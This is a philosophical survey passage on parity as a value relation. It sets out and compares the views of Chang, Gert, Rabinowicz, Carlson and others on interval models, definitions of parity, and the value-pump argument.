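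These repairs have drawbacks. Unlike a range, which describes one item by itself, an ordering covers all the items being compared, and the model does not explain why some orderings are permissible and others are not. Rabinowicz says that the model adds almost nothing to the informal definition of "better", and he counts this in its favour because a formal model should not settle questions that the analysis leaves open. The model does assume that at least one ordering is always permissible. A philosopher who believes that every option is forbidden in some situations might deny this. The model also makes the transitivity of "better than" depend on a requirement of rationality. Rabinowicz's later account, which treats preference as a difference in degrees of favouring, removes this weakness.

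That account partly returns to Gert's idea, since each item again has its own degree. But Rabinowicz now asks which ways of assigning degrees to all the items together are permissible, so he can require the trip with the bonus to have a higher degree than the plain trip in every permissible assignment.

Ranges can also represent parity if they are assigned to pairs of items. Rabinowicz describes a model from Chang's book *Making Comparisons Count* (2002) that starts from a set of legitimate ways of assigning numbers to all the items. Each pair gets the range of differences between its two items' numbers. If Australia with the bonus always scores one more than plain Australia, the difference is always positive, so the bonus makes the trip better. If Australia's number minus South Africa's ranges from −5 to 5, the two trips are on a par. Rabinowicz objects on philosophical grounds that Chang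 treats each assignment as a legitimate evaluation, but an evaluation that puts Australia above South Africa must be incorrect if neither is better. Opposite preferences, however, can both be permissible without either being incorrect.

Gert offered his improved interval model in 2015, but he gave less weight to the model than to its derivation from a response-dependent account of practical rationality, on which what is rational depends partly on how people respond. He thinks this derivation helps explain why people have a concept that Rabinowicz's model fits. Any new model that compares items only by the two ends of their ranges will still fail in the juice case, but one that also restricts which strengths may go together can avoid the problem.

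Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, later used permissible orderings to measure how close incommensurable items come to being commensurable. They call two items incommensurable if none of the three standard relations holds between them, and they measure the share of permissible orderings that rank the first above the second. The cocktail of apple and orange ranks above pineapple in two of the three orderings, so its share is two thirds. If the share is just below one, they call the first item "almost better". Unlike "better than", this relation is not transitive, so a series of items, each almost better than the one before, can end with an item worse than the first.

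## Is parity a basic value relation?

Gert and Chang agree about the hard cases but still disagree about whether parity is a basic value relation. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2016), Chang calls a relation basic if we can naturally understand other relations in terms of it. She admits that there is more than one way to do this. For example, "at least as good as" is enough to define all three standard relations. X is better than Y if X is at least as good as Y but not vice versa, and they are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. So being indefinable cannot be what makes the standard relations basic. Gert and Chang disagree about whether parity is basic in four other senses: that it cannot be defined from the three standard relations, that it does not derive from facts about choice, that it is a single relation, and that it has its own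 role in choice.

### Defining parity from the standard relations

Gert never gave the definition of parity he promised in terms of the standard relations. Chang suggests several candidates, including "comparable, but neither better, nor worse, nor equally good". She argues that such a definition would not make parity less basic than the other relations, because one could just as well define "better than" as "not worse, not equally good, and not on a par". Similarly, one could define red as "not blue, not green, not orange" and so on through the other colours, which would pick out the right things without explaining what it is to be red. The analogy is effective against definitions by exclusion, but it does not rule out a more informative definition, and Chang still has to explain what it is for things to be on a par.

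Another approach is to treat parity as a loose kind of equality. Nien-hê Hsieh proposed that two items are equally good if they belong to the same "clump" of value. Chang objects that law with an extra $1,000 and law without it could both belong to the same clump as philosophy. Both would then be equal to philosophy even though one is better than the other, which equality does not allow. Derek Parfit spoke instead of "imprecise equality". Chang replies that something imprecisely better is still better, but things that are imprecisely equal are not equal, because equality is transitive and imprecise equality is not. She concludes that Parfit was describing a fourth relation.

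Rabinowicz argues that the three standard relations do not determine which items are on a par. Suppose we know, for every pair of items, which standard relation holds, if any. On the fitting-attitude analysis, we then know when a preference or indifference is required. If none of these attitudes is required for a pair, it may be permissible to prefer either item, in which case they are on a par, or impermissible to have any preferential attitude, in which case they are incomparable. Our information is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell which is true. This is awkward for Gert, because his own analysis of value makes his promise so hard to keep.

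Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, nevertheless defines parity using only "better than". He first defines "almost better", a phrase that Hájek and Rabinowicz later used in a different sense. X is almost better than Y if X is not better than Y, but either everything better than X is also better than Y, or everything worse than Y is also worse than X. Two items are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third item is either better than one and almost better than the other, or worse than one and almost worse than the other.

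Suppose the only items are a career in philosophy and a series of legal careers whose salaries rise in steps of $10,000. Philosophy is not better than the lowest-paid legal career, and the only legal careers better than philosophy are those that pay at least $50,000 more than the lowest-paid one. The legal career that pays $40,000 more is then almost better than philosophy, because every career better than it is also better than philosophy. It is also better than the lowest-paid legal career, so the lowest-paid legal career and philosophy are on a par.

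Carlson defends the definition with six premises. Four of them imply that all items on a par satisfy it:

- Parity excludes the three standard relations.
- Two items are not on a par if exactly the same things are better than each and exactly the same things are worse.
- If two items are on a par, something is better than everything that is better than only one of them, or something is worse than everything that is worse than only one of them.
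- A chain of improvements from one item to another always has a finite number of steps.

The other two imply that only items on a par satisfy the definition. One is that any items that satisfy it are comparable, and the other is that comparable items are on a par if no standard relation holds between them. Carlson admits that both are debatable. The first depends on a strengthened version of Chang's chaining argument, and the second assumes that there is no fifth relation.

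Rabinowicz tests Carlson's definition of parity on very small sets of items. Suppose there are only three items, X, Y and Z, and the only betterness relation among them is that Z is better than X. Since nothing is better than Z, Z is trivially almost better than Y, and the definition puts X and Y on a par. But it might be impermissible to have any preferential attitude towards X and Y, in which case they would be incomparable. This does not refute Carlson, because he intends his definition to cover all possible bearers of a kind of value.

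Rabinowicz assumes that value relations consist in facts about permissible and required attitudes, so he thinks that two items could be on a par or incomparable without any difference in what is better than what. Carlson does not make this assumption. He treats "better than" as primitive and uses his premises to connect it to parity. But even if those premises are true, they show only that his definition picks out the pairs that are on a par. Chang therefore interprets accounts like his as nonreductive, though she is unsure whether their authors intend them that way.

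### Deriving parity from choice

Gert also calls parity derivative because he explains it by which choices would be mistakes. Chang objects that this makes "better than" just as derivative. She supports her objection with another analogy from colour, arguing that even if we could define every colour by wavelengths of light, red would still be a colour of the same sort as blue.

Chang writes a definition of "equally good" that Gert might give. Two items are equally good if a person may choose either, but if one were any better, it would be a mistake not to choose it. Items on a par differ only in that both choices may remain permissible after a small improvement to one item. Chang sees no reason why both choices should be permissible in only one way.

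A defender of Gert could answer that the standard relations are simpler than parity. In Rabinowicz's version of the analysis, exactly one attitude is permissible when a standard relation holds, but at least two are permissible when items are on a par. By that measure, however, incomparability, which is just the absence of any positive relation, would be as basic as "better than", since only the lack of an attitude is permissible when items are incomparable.

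Chang suspects that Gert's real objection is to treating parity as something "out there in the world". She replies that parity exists in the same sense as the other three relations, whatever that sense is. If value derives from rational choice, as Gert holds, none of the four relations is basic. All four may be basic if Chang is right that how things compare is a separate question from how to choose.

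### One relation or several?

Gert thinks the six ways in which ranges can overlap are too varied to count as one relation. By Chang's count, adding these six to the three standard relations gives at least nine. She points out that Gert does not claim that any of the six has different logical properties from parity, only that parity can be divided. Whether he is right depends on how we should distinguish value relations, and his only argument relies on a model that fails.

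Rabinowicz's analysis gives a better reason to divide parity, because it does not use ranges. A person may prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent or have no preferential attitude. Any combination of these four might be permissible, provided that at least one is, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 types of value relation:

| Value relation | Permissible attitudes | Number of types |
|---|---|---|
| X is better | Only preferring X | 1 |
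| X is worse | Only preferring Y | 1 |
| Equally good | Only indifference | 1 |
| X is at least as good, but neither better nor equally good | Preferring X and indifference | 1 |
| X is at most as good, but neither worse nor equally good | Preferring Y and indifference | 1 |
| On a par | Preferring X and preferring Y, with or without indifference, and with or without having no attitude | 4 |
| Incomparable | Only having no attitude | 1 |
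| Other mixed types | Having no attitude, together with indifference, one of the two preferences, or both indifference and one preference | 5 |

There could be fewer types of parity. If indifference is always permissible when it is permissible to prefer either item, only two types remain. If having no attitude is also always permissible in such cases, only one type remains. David Braddon-Mitchell gave Rabinowicz a possible counterexample to the first condition. One may prefer analytic philosophy to continental philosophy or the reverse, but it seems irrational to be indifferent between them.

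There could also be many more types, because the table ignores how X and Y compare with other things. If we consider three items together, there are 28 possible combinations of attitudes, and so 2²⁸ − 1 (more than 268 million) types of relation. Counting types therefore cannot show how many relations are basic. We also distinguish "slightly better" from "much better" without concluding that "better" is more than one relation. The central feature of all four types of parity is that opposite preferences are permissible.

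A bigger problem for Chang is the type in which X is at least as good as Y but neither better than Y nor equally good, since this is not parity on Rabinowicz's definition either. In the formal model from her 2002 book, Chang counts the corresponding cases as parity, but Rabinowicz finds this implausible because the relation favours X. If he is right, the three standard relations and parity do not cover all the ways items can be comparable.

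In her positive account of parity, Chang distinguishes value relations by the magnitude and bias of the evaluative difference between two items, where bias means which item the difference favours, if any. If X is better than Y, the difference favours X and has some magnitude. If they are equally good, it favours neither and its magnitude is zero. If they are on a par, it favours neither but still has some magnitude. For example, Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in very different ways, but the difference favours neither of them. Incomparable items have no evaluative difference at all, not even one of zero. Since a difference of zero cannot favour either item, exactly four relations are possible between comparable items: better, worse, equally good and on a par.

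Chang had earlier compared an unbiased difference to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 air miles in either direction. Carlson objects that neither city has more distance than the other, whereas a better item has more value. The analogy would need a property that cities have to different degrees, such as how far north they are, but Glasgow is farther north, so that difference would be biased. If the difference between items on a par is one of kind, not amount, Carlson finds parity hard to distinguish from incomparability.

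In 2016, Chang kept her account and explained that we can rank differences without measuring them in units. For example, the difference in creativity between Mozart and Michelangelo might be smaller than the difference between Mozart and Talentlessi. This gives some meaning to "magnitude", but it does not explain how two items can differ in value without either having more of it, which was Carlson's objection.

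### The value pump

Parity could be a genuine relation without having its own role in choice. Chang notes that Parfit thinks we should treat imprecisely equal options as we treat incomparable ones, while James Griffin thinks we should treat "roughly equal" options as we treat equally good ones. But a role that no other relation could fill would be a further argument for parity.

Chang looks for this role in series of choices. Suppose A is a legal career, A+ is the same career with an extra $1,000 a year, and B is a career in philosophy that is on a par with both. A student offered A+ may swap it for B, because the two are on a par. If she can then swap B for A, she may do so for the same reason. But she would then have A when she could have kept A+, a result called a value pump. This cannot happen among equally good options, because any series of swaps would leave her with something as good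 as what she started with.

In 2005, Chang concluded that a person who has chosen B over A+ may not then choose A over B. Without the earlier choice, she could have chosen either. Chang therefore distinguishes three senses in which it may be "rationally permissible" to choose either option:

- **Equally good options:** reason permits either choice, whatever the person's other choices are.
- **Incomparable options:** reason gives no answer about which to choose, or even about whether either choice is permissible.
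- **Options on a par:** reason permits either choice, but only given certain assumptions about the person's other choices.

Gert blocks the value pump with a separate consistency requirement. Choosing B over A+ suggests that the student values B at least as much as A+, and choosing A over B suggests that she values A at least as much as B. Together, the choices suggest that she values A at least as much as A+, which is irrational. Chang calls the consistency requirement "free-floating" and says that defenders of parity treat it as part of properly valuing items on a par. But she does not explain how it follows from parity, and both proposals forbid the same swap. Rabinowicz's intersection model suggests a simpler explanation. Any permissible ordering that ranks B above A+ also ranks B above A, so no single ordering supports both swaps.

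Boot (2008) argues in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* that none of this distinguishes parity from incomparability. If B were incomparable with A+ and A, the same two swaps would cause the same loss, and the student would have the same reason to make her choices consistent. Chang accepts that incomparable options can create a value pump, but says the loss then arises because reason does not settle what to choose. Boot replies that reason fails to determine the choice whether the options are on a par or incomparable. He also points out that Chang first says choosing either of two incomparable options is permissible, then says reason does not settle whether it is.

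Chang could remove this inconsistency by withdrawing her first statement. But the difference between the two cases would still not affect which swaps the student should avoid. We would also need to know that parity differs from incomparability before we could say that reason gives an answer in only one of the cases. So the value pump is not an independent argument for parity.

### Chang's later view of the second swap

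In "Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?" (2021), her chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, Chang calls such losses "normative leakage" and argues that they can be rationally permissible. Her example is someone who chooses interior design over banking, then gives up design for the same banking career without its year-end bonus. To explain why this need not be a mistake, Chang imagines a world without hard choices, where reasons would settle every decision and people would only have to follow them. In the actual world, hard choices let people decide the direction of their lives and later change it, even at some loss. In her abstract, in *Selected Publications*, she suggests that this may be part of the point of hard cases.

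Chang now thinks that a person faced with options on a par may either commit to one, which creates a new reason to choose it, or "drift" into one for reasons they already have. If someone commits to interior design because of the autonomy it offers, design may become better for them than banking, with or without the bonus. Switching to banking would then be a mistake. Chang cites her 2005 article to support the idea that an earlier choice can block a later loss in this way.

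In Chang's 2005 position, choosing B over A+ was enough to rule out the second swap, but in her 2021 position the earlier choice rules it out only if a commitment has made B better than A. Someone who drifted into interior design may therefore switch to banking without the bonus. Chang thus abandons the general prohibition that gave parity its distinctive role in 2005. She also departs from Gert, whose consistency requirement would still forbid the switch.

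The new view gives Chang an argument against those who explain hard cases by vagueness. John Broome, who defends that explanation in the same volume, holds that anyone who makes both swaps must have made a mistake. But the new view does not help Chang distinguish parity from incomparability. Boot had already objected to an early version of her idea that the will can create reasons when options are on a par, and pointed out that Joseph Raz also leaves the choice between incomparable options to the will.

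### Gert's reconciliation

In 2015, Gert wrote that his earlier article had only "seemed to criticize" Chang's proposal. He now sees the three views as complementary: Chang argues that parity exists, Rabinowicz models it, and Gert helps explain why we have the concept.

Chang accepts some of this. In 2016 she cited both Gert's and Rabinowicz's models as allowing for parity, but noted that Rabinowicz's depends on a view of value that one might reject. She still holds that parity is sui generis, a relation of its own kind. In Andersson and Herlitz, she calls it a fourth "master relation", which can hold between reasons or bodies of evidence as well as between careers. Gert can agree that parity is as basic as "better than". But he derives value relations from facts about rational responses, so it is hard to see how he could consider either one sui generis.
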